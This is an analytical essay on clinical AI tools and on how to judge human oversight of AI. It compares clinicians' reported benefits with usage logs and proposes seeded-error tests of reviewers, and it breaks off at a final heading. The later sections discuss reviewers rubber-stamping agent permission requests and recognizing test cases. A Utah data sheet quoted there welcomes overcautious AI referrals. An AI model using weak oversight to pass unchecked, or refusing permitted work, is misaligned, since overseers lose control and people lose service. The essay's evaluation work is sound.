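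Some of the most detailed comparisons involve tools that summarize a patient's record or draft a note. These tools give clinicians no treatment recommendation to follow or reject. They are a good place to start because stated and logged measures can both cover the minutes a task takes, and no panel of experts is needed to determine which is right.

### Easier work that takes as long

In early 2026, Chin, Zhu and colleagues randomly assigned 284 outpatient clinicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to work with or without a chart summarizer in Epic, the hospital's record software. The trial's registration, UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, lists clinicians' own ratings of their task load as the main outcome and time from Epic's logs as an exploratory one. After 90 days, according to Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite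 lower burnout* (2026), the summarizer had reduced reported task load by 27.4 points on a 400-point scale and burnout by 0.20 points on a 4-point scale, but saved only 1.2 seconds per charting encounter.

Epic generated 74,474 summaries, or about 520 for each clinician who had the tool. If each summary belonged to one encounter, the tool saved each clinician about ten minutes over three months. Clinicians interacted with only 14.2% of the summaries, so the average includes many encounters in which the tool could hardly have helped. Even if the whole saving came from the summaries they interacted with, it was about eight seconds per summary.

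Stanford tested an AI tool that drafts discharge summaries, which tell a patient's other doctors what happened during a hospital stay. For ten weeks in 2025, 11 doctors on a 24-bed unit received drafts by email every morning. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that the doctors thought they saved more than 10 minutes per summary, while the logged saving was three minutes at most. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the measured average was 2.9 minutes, which was not statistically significant. In more than 65% of responses, doctors reported some saving, and in nearly a third they put it above 15 minutes. One of the researchers estimates that she needs 15 to 30 minutes to write a summary from scratch, so a saving of more than 15 minutes would be at least half of that time, and sometimes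 all of it.

In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier version of Epic's summarizer with 22 volunteers at NYU Langone Health. UCLA also ran a randomized trial of two AI scribes, DAX and Nabla, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) compares the trial's 238 physicians, who had DAX, Nabla or neither. The table compares what clinicians reported with what the logs showed.

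| Tool | Clinicians reported | Logs showed | Did they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA chart summaries | Task load down 27.4 points | 1.2 seconds saved per encounter | Less effort, no real time saving |
| Stanford discharge summaries | More than 10 minutes saved per summary | 2.9 minutes saved, not significant | No |
| NYU chart summaries | 55% said the tool saved time | 18 seconds saved per visit, not significant | Unclear |
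| DAX scribe, UCLA | Task load down 39.9 points | Time in notes down 1.7%, not significant | Less effort, no clear time saving |
| Nabla scribe, UCLA | Task load down 31.7 points, not quite significant | Time in notes down 9.5% | Yes, roughly |

Nabla users reported slightly less relief than DAX users, the opposite of what we would expect if clinicians felt less burdened because they saved time. The margins of error are wide and overlap almost completely, so this difference isn't evidence that DAX is less tiring than Nabla. The trial does show that physicians can report a lighter load without measurably saving time.

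The NYU survey and logs may agree better than they appear to. Twelve of the 22 clinicians said the tool saved them time, and time spent reviewing charts fell for 11 of the 17 with complete logs. The survey question was whether the tool saved time, not how much, so a clinician who saved five seconds could truthfully agree. But even if the tool had no effect, review times would fall for about half of the clinicians by chance. Silberlust and colleagues report the survey and log results separately, so it is unclear whether the clinicians who reported saving time were the ones whose review times fell.

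Most of the time saved at NYU came from the six clinicians who had spent longest on each chart. Their average fell by 49 seconds, from 5:58 to 5:09, while the others saved one second. This could be a real benefit for slow readers, or it could be regression to the mean, because people who are unusually slow in one period tend to be closer to average in the next. Silberlust and colleagues had no control group and acknowledge the problem.

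Surveys and logs agree more clearly when the time saved is large enough to notice. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* describes a randomized trial in which a scribe reduced work exhaustion and cut documentation time by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day.

### Can the survey and the log both be right?

The Stanford researchers think that checking and revising a draft felt like less effort than writing one from scratch. If so, the survey and the log are both accurate, because the survey measures effort and the log measures time. A doctor who spends 20 minutes correcting a draft may be less tired afterward than one who spends 20 minutes writing.

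This is a good explanation of the UCLA results, where clinicians rated their workload and exhaustion. It can't fully explain Stanford's, because the doctors there estimated the time saved in minutes. The 2.9-minute average may include the 43% of discharges for which the doctor ignored the draft. If it does, and if only the drafts that doctors used saved time, each of those saved about five minutes, still half of what the doctors believed. The true saving could also be smaller than the logged figure, because the drafts arrived by email and a log of work in the medical record would not include time spent reading them in email.

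The work probably had become easier, as the doctors said, but they overestimated how much faster it was. A hospital that wants to keep its doctors might reasonably buy the tool based on the survey. But if it schedules more patients on the assumption that each discharge takes ten minutes less, it will overload those doctors. TechTarget reports that the researchers worried about this, since higher demands could cancel out the reduction in burnout.

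Reported relief may also come partly from expectation. Clinicians in the UCLA summarizer trial knew whether they had the tool. Those who had it may have rated their work as lighter because they expected it to be, and those in the control group may have rated theirs as heavier because they knew they had missed out. Random assignment does not remove either effect. The Stanford evidence is weaker because it comes from a survey answered by ten doctors. Their average exhaustion score fell from 1.75 to 1.20, but two of the ten reported more burnout and three reported a higher cognitive load.

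One could test whether expectation explains the relief by checking whether clinicians who used more summaries reported more of it. If those who almost never opened a summary reported just as much relief, the summaries could hardly have caused it. If heavier users reported more relief, the result would be harder to interpret, because people who like a tool also use it more.

The UCLA clinicians' opinions were not consistent with each other either. They reported a lower task load but gave the summarizer a net promoter score of −22, meaning that the share who would not recommend it exceeded the share who would enthusiastically recommend it by 22 percentage points. More than half (57.1%) raised concerns about inaccurate information or other limitations. A hospital's conclusion about whether the tool was a success would therefore have depended on whether it asked clinicians about their workload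 or about recommending the tool.

About two-thirds of the clinicians still used the summarizer at some point in the third month, so Yesil Science goes too far in interpreting the low use and poor score as rejection. A doctor who has known a patient for ten years may not need a summary. The log may also have missed some use, because it would not count a clinician who read a summary on the screen without clicking on it.

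Neither workload nor logged time shows whether clinicians relied on the summaries safely. At NYU, one summary contained the false statement that a patient was not taking an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots. Five of the 22 clinicians said that they sometimes skipped the full notes because they had read the summary. Skipping the notes saves time and probably makes the work feel easier, so both measures would probably improve if more clinicians stopped checking the summaries against the notes.

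### Use is not reliance

Using a system means opening it or having it run during a visit. Everyone in a clinic may use a system and still rely on it very little. The clearest example comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a one-year internship.

Penda's software, AI Consult, uses a language model from OpenAI to check for mistakes in the clinician's notes, tests, diagnosis and treatment. The first version ran only when a clinician clicked a button, which happened in about 60% of visits. In 2025, Penda introduced a version that runs in the background of every visit and shows the result as a color. Green means no concern, yellow is a warning that the clinician may open, and red is a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before she continues. She can then change her decision or keep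 it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared 57 clinicians who saw these alerts with 49 who did not, over 39,849 visits. Its main measure of whether clinicians acted on the advice was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the software's last rating of at least one part of the visit was still red. The software also ran for the comparison group without showing alerts, so Penda could calculate the same rate for those clinicians.

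At first, the rate was between 35% and 40% in both groups, and clinicians in the AI group resolved hardly more problems than colleagues who saw no alerts. By the usual measures of adoption, the launch would still have been a complete success, because the software ran during every visit in the AI group and every red alert required a click.

Penda then fixed technical problems that had slowed the alerts, appointed respected clinicians to coach their colleagues, and showed each clinician how her rate compared with everyone else's. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group. Independent physicians who read samples of the notes also found a larger benefit after these changes.

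| Reduction in errors, compared with clinicians without alerts | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (not significant) | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% (not significant) | 12.7% |

Korom and colleagues surveyed clinicians at the end of the study, and 36 of the 57 who had the tool replied. All 36 said that it improved the quality of their care, and 75% said that it did so substantially. Their answers are consistent with the log, since errors did fall. But the survey came after the coaching, so it can't show what clinicians thought in the first month, when they were acting on few of the alerts. If they already liked the tool then, a survey that month would not have shown how few alerts they acted on.

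If everyone answers a survey favorably, the answers also cannot be used to identify the people who ignore the advice. The clinicians with the highest left-in-red rates improved for a while and then slipped back, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had lost interest. These clinicians may have been among the 21 who did not reply. Penda could not compare clinicians' opinions with their logs because the survey was anonymous.

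The left-in-red rate is also an imperfect measure. The reviewing physicians found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits whose treatment was left in red, compared with 33.6% of those left in green. But nearly a third of the visits left in red had no treatment error, and some of those clinicians were presumably right to disregard the alert. For the choice of tests, the color had no clear relationship with errors.

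A clinician can also clear a red alert without treating the patient differently. The software evaluates only what she types, so a fuller note may be enough to turn the alert yellow. Ranking clinicians by their rates gives them a reason to do this. The reviewing physicians judged the same notes, so they would have credited some of these changes as better care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

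### Following part of the advice

A trial designed mainly to measure patient outcomes began four days after that study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in the same network to work with or without AI Consult. This time, the researchers added no incentives to use its advice. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and what the clinicians did about them.

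| What the panel judged | Result (of 1,000 alerts) |
|---|---|
| The advice | 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree |
| Whether the clinician followed it | 195 fully, 573 partly, 232 not at all |
| Whether the clinician's response was justified | 284 justified, 716 not justified |

Clinicians fully followed at most 195 of the 918 good recommendations and disregarded at least part of the other 723. Under-reliance was a bigger problem than over-reliance in these clinics, although the 42 poor recommendations could have done harm if clinicians followed them.

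Many of the unjustified responses must have been partial ones. Even if the panel had objected to every case in which the clinician followed the advice completely or not at all, that would account for only 427 of the 716. At least 289 of the 573 partial responses were therefore unjustified too. A log that counted any change as acceptance would give an acceptance rate of 76.8%, and a log that required full compliance would give 19.5%. Neither figure would reveal that the panel disapproved of so many of the cases in between. (The left-in-red rate is different again, since it counts visits, and a partial correction that turns red into yellow counts as a success.)

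The panel may have judged some clinicians too harshly. A clinical officer may know that a patient can't afford a test or refuses to go to a hospital, and if she doesn't write this down, a reviewer could think she ignored good advice for no reason.

Agweyu and colleagues cite interviews and other research in the same network, in which clinical officers described AI Consult as an aid that made them more thorough and left them in charge. These accounts may well be accurate. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes of clinicians who had the tool, with odds about 1.7 times as high. But clinicians can be right that a tool helps them and still leave most of its serious warnings only partly addressed, so asking them whether it is useful doesn't measure how much of its advice they disregard.

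Better notes did not lead to a detectable improvement in patients' health. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Some clinicians in the control group may also have learned from AI Consult in the earlier study, which would have made the groups more alike.

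### Why use declines

Use of a new tool often falls within weeks, even when its output is good. SHAKED, a decision support system that combines several language models, ran for four weeks in one of two parallel units of a busy emergency department. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, but that the share of cases in which doctors used the system fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks.

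Yesil blames fatigue, because each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open the software by 28%. At that rate, a doctor who opens it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

The decline from week to week more likely happened because the novelty wore off. Doctors try a new system on all sorts of patients, partly from curiosity and partly because the researchers have just asked them to, and then stop opening it for patients where it adds nothing to what they already know. Tiredness within a shift is a poor explanation for the decline. Doctors start each shift no more tired than they started the last, so average use should stay the same unless shifts grew longer or busier.

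Use of the UCLA summarizer declined similarly over three months. The share of clinicians who used it at least once a month fell from 88.7% to 66.2%, and the share of summaries they interacted with fell faster, from 21.5% to 10.5%. If the clinicians who stopped had been average users and the rest had carried on as before, the share of summaries would have fallen only to about 16%. So roughly half of the decline in interaction came from clinicians who stopped using the tool, and the rest from those who used it less.

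Declining use can be a good sign if clinicians have learned which patients the tool helps with, but it is a bad sign if they have forgotten about it, find it slow, or have lost confidence in it after one conspicuous mistake. Click counts don't distinguish these cases. A hospital would have to check whether clinicians still open the tool for the patients who would benefit most, and ask some of the clinicians who stopped using it why they stopped.

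For planning, a hospital should give more weight to the last month of a trial than to the average. The 14.2% for the whole UCLA trial includes a first month in which clinicians were still trying out the summarizer, and the rate may have fallen further after the third month, when it was 10.5%. Surveys need the same caution, since NYU surveyed its clinicians after one month, when novelty may also have influenced their opinions.

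Another problem with pilot studies is that they often recruit enthusiasts. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a Belgian university hospital that answers questions about a patient's record and drafts notes. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians had 482 conversations with it, or about 17 each. After the hospital made it available to everyone, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations in five months, or about three per person per month. Some users will have joined late, so the true monthly rate is somewhat higher, but probably not close to 17.

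The Belgian assistant was still a success by most standards. More than half of the clinicians used it at least weekly, mostly to find or summarize information. But a hospital that budgeted for 17 conversations a month from everyone would have been far off.

### Clinicians choose their cases

Clinicians who can decide when to use a tool use it more for some kinds of patients than others. In the emergency department, the odds that a doctor would use SHAKED were about three times as high for radiology consultations as for others. Yesil suggests that doctors saved it for complicated decisions where it was most worth the effort. One of the Stanford researchers, a hospital doctor, found the drafts most helpful for complicated patients with long stays whom she had met shortly before they left. One draft drew attention to anemia that was not the reason for the patient's admission but that the patient's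 regular doctor needed to know about.

This kind of selection can explain part of the gap between surveys and logs. A clinician who opens one summary in seven, choosing the patients with the longest records, can truthfully report that the summaries help her a lot. Her answer covers only the patients for whom she chose to use the tool. The log measures the tool's effect on her working day by averaging over all seven patients, including the six for whom she had no use for it.

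The Stanford survey probably has this problem. Doctors gave safety feedback on only 100 of the 1,274 drafts. The reported savings most likely also come from feedback on individual drafts, since a figure of just over 65% is hard to obtain from 10 or 11 people. Doctors may have been more willing to comment on drafts they had used.

Selection also affects how accurate a system appears. Suppose a system is right in 95% of simple cases and 70% of difficult ones, and half of all cases are difficult. Its overall accuracy is 82.5%. If doctors open it for 10% of simple cases and 50% of difficult ones, its advice is right in only about 74% of the cases where they see it. A reviewer who sampled outputs from all patients would therefore overestimate how good the advice was when doctors consulted it. For the same reason, the finding that 99 of 100 outputs were appropriate is evidence about SHAKED's output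 in general, not about the cases in which doctors most wanted help.

Comparing patients for whom doctors used a tool with patients for whom they did not would be even more misleading. If doctors use it for the sickest patients, those patients will do worse, and the tool will appear to harm them. The UCLA and Penda trials avoided this by randomly assigning clinicians and counting all their patients, whether or not the clinician used the tool. However, this makes a benefit confined to a few patients hard to detect. In the SHAKED study, patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. But by the end doctors used the system for fewer than a third of patients, so even a considerable effect on those patients might not have shown in the average.

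Rates of use, like override rates, depend on what the hospital counts. Stanford's doctors used a draft in 57% of discharges (about 219 of 384), but the tool wrote a new draft for every patient every night, and a patient needs only one discharge summary. If doctors used one draft for each of those 219 discharges, they used about 17% of the drafts. That is close to the 14.2% at UCLA, whereas the 57% figure is about four times as high.

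### Feedback fades while use continues

Many tools let clinicians comment on individual outputs, usually with a button or a short list of complaints. Hospitals like these comments because they are easy to collect and arrive while the clinician still remembers the case. In the Belgian hospital, the number of comments fell after the pilot, although the assistant had far more users by then. Yuksel's explanation is that people stop volunteering opinions about a tool once it is part of their ordinary work.

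There is good reason to expect this, because physicians in a pilot know that someone is waiting for their comments, and they may see the software change in response. A year later, a comment takes the same few seconds, but the clinician may never learn whether anyone read it. If she does not comment, she could be satisfied, have found a way around a problem, or not have noticed one.

The last possibility is the most worrying, because clinicians can report only the mistakes they notice, and they usually notice them by checking the record. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 summaries contain a serious error. If clinicians check half of the summaries against the full notes and report a fifth of the errors they find, the hospital receives three reports per 1,000 summaries. If they come to trust the tool and check only a tenth, it receives an average of 0.6. Reports fall by 80% even though the number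 of errors has not changed, and the hospital may conclude that the tool has improved.

Voluntary comments can also differ from the same people's survey answers. At NYU, all 22 clinicians completed the survey, and 86% rated the summaries' accuracy as good or better. Sixteen clinicians used the optional button to comment on 444 summaries, and they marked 60.6% as useful and accurate. These figures are compatible because a clinician can think a tool is generally accurate and still complain that a particular summary is too long. People may also be more likely to press the button when something annoys them.

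Clinicians' comments need checking whether they are favorable or critical. NYU staff and Epic engineers reviewed the 13 summaries that clinicians had marked as inaccurate or made up. Some contained real and potentially dangerous errors, such as the one about the anticoagulant. Several others were correct, and the clinician had overlooked the information in the record. At Stanford, a doctor rated one draft as likely to cause moderate harm because it left out that a course of antibiotics was complete, but independent reviewers decided that it posed no risk.

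Yuksel recommends adding automated monitoring when comments decline. Monitoring can show that people are still using the assistant, and perhaps that its answers have become slower or longer, but not whether clinicians are accepting its mistakes. The Kenyan trial came much closer to measuring that by having experts review a large sample of alerts and what the clinician did about each one. This method doesn't depend on anyone noticing or reporting a problem. But it is expensive, and the physicians who rated notes in the earlier Penda study agreed only modestly about whether a visit contained an error (kappas between 0.22 and 0.29).

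## What this means for evaluating human oversight of more capable AI

Many plans for using more capable AI depend on a person who reviews the system's work and can stop it. A physician signs a prescription that software has drafted, or a programmer approves a command before an AI agent (a system that acts through tools, for example by running code) carries it out. The research on clinicians suggests an argument about how to judge whether this arrangement works:

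1. Oversight protects against a system's errors only if people intervene when the system is wrong.
2. Their reported trust or confidence doesn't show that they do.
3. Neither does the rate at which they intervene, unless someone knows which outputs were wrong.
4. An organization that relies on oversight therefore has to test it on cases where it knows the right answer.

The argument is mostly sound, but its conclusion is a little too narrow, because a randomized comparison can measure protection without a known answer for every case. The conclusion is also hard to act on when the AI is better at the task than its reviewer.

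One objection to the first premise is that oversight has other purposes, such as making a named person responsible for the decision and reassuring patients. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a Gallup survey in which over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, but only if a clinician could review and override them. A reviewer who never caught a mistake would still meet that condition. Presumably respondents would feel differently if they knew the reviewer caught nothing, so their answers are a reason to check whether reviewers catch mistakes.

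### Approvals and interruptions

The clinical studies provide good support for the second premise. People who trusted a system more tended to accept more of its advice, both good and bad. Ratings of a single recommendation are more informative, but the nurses and physicians who trusted wrong recommendations less still accepted half of them.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic thinks this suggests that many users click through without reviewing each command. That may be true, but the rate alone doesn't establish it. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. The 97% is compatible with excellent review and with none, just as a doctor who overrides alerts at random can have the same override rate as one who always overrides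 correctly.

Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They probably read plans more carefully. But a user can also reject a safe plan because she wants something else, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how often users notice a dangerous one.

Interruptions are also hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let the agent run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of uninterrupted work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for problems instead of approving every action.

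This is plausible, but many interruptions don't involve catching a mistake. Users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, where more goes wrong. Nobody measured how often the agent needed stopping, so an interruption rate of 9% could be high or low.

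Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session in late 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent had evidently improved, so people had good reason to intervene less. They could also have become less attentive, but we can't tell from the intervention count whether they did.

Anthropic ran one test that distinguishes good review from careless review. It hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, whatever the tester clicked. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests.

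Anthropic published these results to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and a programmer protecting her company's database might well do better. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Part of the decline over a session could arise because people who click quickly get through more requests and so were more likely to reach 50.

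### Do clinical findings transfer to other work?

The third premise transfers completely because it is arithmetic, but the size of the problem may differ. A doctor usually knows things about the patient that the software does not, so she can check its advice against independent evidence. A programmer approving a command may have only the command and the agent's explanation of it. However, programmers often find out within minutes that something has broken, while a doctor may never learn that a diagnosis was wrong. A programmer may also face hundreds of requests in a day, most of them trivial.

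Results do not transfer reliably even within medicine. The dermatologists described earlier hardly ever changed their answers, while the radiologists reading mammograms often went along with wrong suggestions. Neither the 13.6% from Anthropic's test nor any figure from the clinical studies is a sound estimate of how well people oversee AI in general, because a catch rate applies only to the reviewers, system and kinds of error tested. The clinical research does support a general suspicion that confident, experienced reviewers miss a lot, and it provides methods for checking whether they do.

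### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that someone deliberately places among real or realistic outputs. Airports have used the same idea for decades in threat image projection, where software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener learns whether she caught the fictional item, and the airport learns her detection rate. Real bombs are so rare that airports could learn almost nothing about their screeners' performance from those cases alone.

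The same arithmetic applies to AI oversight. Suppose that reviewers catch all 60 of 60 seeded errors. Their true miss rate, m, might still not be zero, because reviewers who miss a few percent of errors could catch 60 in a row by luck. The chance of that is (1 − m)⁶⁰, and the 95% upper bound is the value of m that makes this chance 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

Dividing 3 by the number of errors gives a quick approximation. The table also shows how many ordinary cases it would take to collect that many errors if 1% of the system's outputs were wrong.

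| Errors, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Ordinary cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 3,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 6,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 30,000 |

These bounds are the best possible results. If reviewers miss three of the 60 errors, the upper bound rises to about 12%. Waiting for natural errors also takes more work than the last column shows, because experts would have to read all 6,000 cases to find the 60 errors.

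A test of human oversight needs correct outputs as well as seeded errors, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Including both lets the organization separately measure how well reviewers distinguish correct outputs from errors (discrimination) and their overall tendency to accept or reject outputs (response bias).

Seeding can also change the behavior it measures. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If a hospital adds 60 seeded errors to 3,000 outputs that already contain 30 real ones, it roughly triples the error rate, and its reviewers may become more alert than usual. Adding seeded errors at a lower rate reduces this problem but makes the test take longer.

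When a hospital inserts errors to test a reviewer, the choice of errors matters at least as much as their number. An obviously absurd dose tests only whether she is paying attention. To find out whether she would catch the system's mistakes, the hospital should use ones the system has made, such as errors discovered months later.

Patient care limits the use of planted errors. Unlike a fictional gun on a screen, a wrong dose in a real patient's record can hurt someone if the reviewer misses it and nobody stops the order in time. A hospital can avoid this danger by inventing the patient as well as the error, or by using old cases whose outcome it already knows. Even then, every test case takes time away from real patients, which would be hard to justify in a crowded emergency department. Staff should know that tests occur, though not when. They should also know whether the hospital will use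 the results to improve the system or to discipline them, because reviewers who fear punishment may reject more recommendations.

### Withholding advice and reviewing later

A hospital can measure the effect of advice without planting errors in it by showing the advice to a random half of its clinicians and comparing the two groups' results. NYU Langone Health plans a trial like this for software that drafts summaries of patients' hospital stays, according to *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* in Becker's Hospital Review. The researchers will compare clinicians who have the tool with those who don't on the quality of their notes and the time they spend on them.

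The argument's conclusion is therefore too narrow. If patients do better or worse when clinicians see the advice than when it is withheld, the hospital has learned something important without knowing the right answer in each case. But this comparison tests the advice and the clinician together. To measure the protection from oversight alone, an organization would have to keep the AI's decisions and withhold the reviewer from a random half of them. That would be acceptable only where mistakes are minor or easy to reverse.

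Withholding advice also has ethical limits, because it is fair to patients only if nobody knows whether the advice helps. A hospital could hardly switch off a warning that it knows prevents deaths. If the system instead runs silently, as in the first Nairobi study, where the software rated the comparison group's visits without showing clinicians the ratings, researchers may hold a record of a serious warning that nobody treating the patient has seen. They therefore need to decide beforehand when they will step in.

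The remaining method is to have experts examine decisions afterward. NYU Langone did this for 100 general medicine admissions. Resident physicians edited a smaller share of the AI's drafts than of physicians' drafts, but the senior physicians who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. A hospital looking only at edits would have concluded that the AI's drafts needed less correction. The senior physicians did rate the AI's drafts as more complete. The hospital has since linked each fact in a draft to the note it came from, which makes checking easier but doesn't guarantee that residents will check.

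Later review has to cover approvals as well as rejections, since the missed errors are among the approvals. Experts can share the reviewer's blind spots, and the panels described earlier often disagreed with one another. But experts have more time than the reviewer and sometimes know what happened to the patient.

### Reviewers who recognize the test

Fictitious patients can be easy to spot because they may have no previous visits or a suspiciously tidy history. A reviewer who recognizes a test will take more care with it, so her score will be a poor measure of her ordinary work.

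If she recognizes a share g of the seeded errors and catches all of those, and catches a share c of the rest, her observed catch rate is:

observed rate = g + (1 − g) × c

Suppose she catches 80% overall but recognizes 30% of the tests. Then c is (0.8 − 0.3) / 0.7, or about 71%, and her miss rate in ordinary work is 29% instead of 20%. The organization can estimate g by asking reviewers to mark any case they suspect is a test. It also has to count how often they mark genuine cases, because a reviewer who marks every case will identify every test.

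A better check is to compare how often reviewers catch seeded errors with how often they catch natural ones that later review uncovers. If they catch 90% of the seeded errors but only 50% of comparable natural ones, they are probably recognizing the tests, or the seeded errors are too easy.

If reviewers read every case more carefully because any of them might be a test, the testing program itself improves oversight, and the organization would be unwise to end it after a good result.

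### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is using physician review to decide how much independence to give an AI. In January 2026 the state began a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Patients answer questions about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, and the software then either recommends a renewal or passes the request to a physician. It can't prescribe controlled substances or start a new treatment.

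Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces physician review of the software's decisions in three phases. Physicians review every decision for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy, and every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterward. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The company must report how often the software approves requests and how often physicians agree with it. In later phases, it must also report how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and a patient satisfaction score.

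Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, when physicians were still reviewing everything. Per 100 requests, they work out as follows:

| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (72) | 65.5 | 6.5 |
| AI passed the request to a physician (28) | 19.3 | 8.7 |

When physicians disagreed with a renewal, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. When they disagreed with a referral, they thought the software had been too cautious. The state's data sheet describes overcaution in a new system as "appropriate and welcome".

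The agreement rate for recommended renewals is 91%. Fierce Healthcare also reports 97%, which is the share of renewals that either the first physician or a second one found appropriate. The 91% is the fairer figure because the second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed, which could only raise the rate. Two physicians who decided by tossing coins would score 75% on the combined measure.

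Even the 91% is little evidence of safety, because the physicians were judging from information that the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a symptom, both it and the physicians could be wrong. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, points out that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is good evidence that the software behaves like a typical physician in routine cases, but weak evidence about rare, dangerous cases, because they hardly affect an agreement rate.

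Agreement is also a risky basis for reducing oversight. If physicians approved every recommendation without reading it, agreement would be perfect and the case for removing them would look strongest, even though their review was worthless. Utah's physicians disagreed in about 15% of cases, so they were clearly not doing that, but nobody has shown that those cases included the ones that mattered most.

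Physicians would review too few errors to show how well they catch them. If 1% of decisions were dangerously wrong, the first 250 patients would include two or three of these errors. In the last phase, a service handling 1,000 renewals a month would make about ten a month, and physicians reviewing 5–10% of renewals would see one every month or two. At that rate, they would need 5 to 10 years to review 60 errors, but the agreement lasts 12 months. Fierce Healthcare describes a lighter second phase than the contract does, with physicians sampling 10% of cases. In 1,000 cases, that would reduce the expected number of reviewed errors from ten to one.

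Utah has other safeguards. Pharmacists can question any renewal, and the state has removed one drug from the list and begun an independent evaluation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update after about three months, states that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents and that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as posing at most minor-to-moderate risk. Renewal by clinicians is also imperfect, since the proposal notes that they often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient.

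The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the program immediately, partly because patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years without an assessment. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot had guardrails and that it looked forward to involving the board more in vetting and oversight. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

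A seeded test would address this dispute more directly than another month of agreement rates. During the first phase, the state could add 60 fictitious patients with wrong recommendations to the physicians' queue, mixed with fictitious patients whose recommendations were right, and cancel any prescription before it reached a pharmacy. No real patient would be at risk. The test would probably overstate how well the physicians catch errors, because they might recognize some of the fictitious cases and because 60 errors among a few hundred cases is far above the natural rate. A poor result would therefore be stronger evidence that they miss errors in practice.

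Utah has since approved a pilot with higher stakes. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that issues first prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the app prescribes by itself and a physician reviews the prescriptions at the end of each day. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. If 1% of the app's prescriptions were seriously wrong, the first 100 would have a 37% chance of containing no such error. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations in earlier cases, but this figure has the same limits as the one for renewals.

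### When the AI is better than its reviewer

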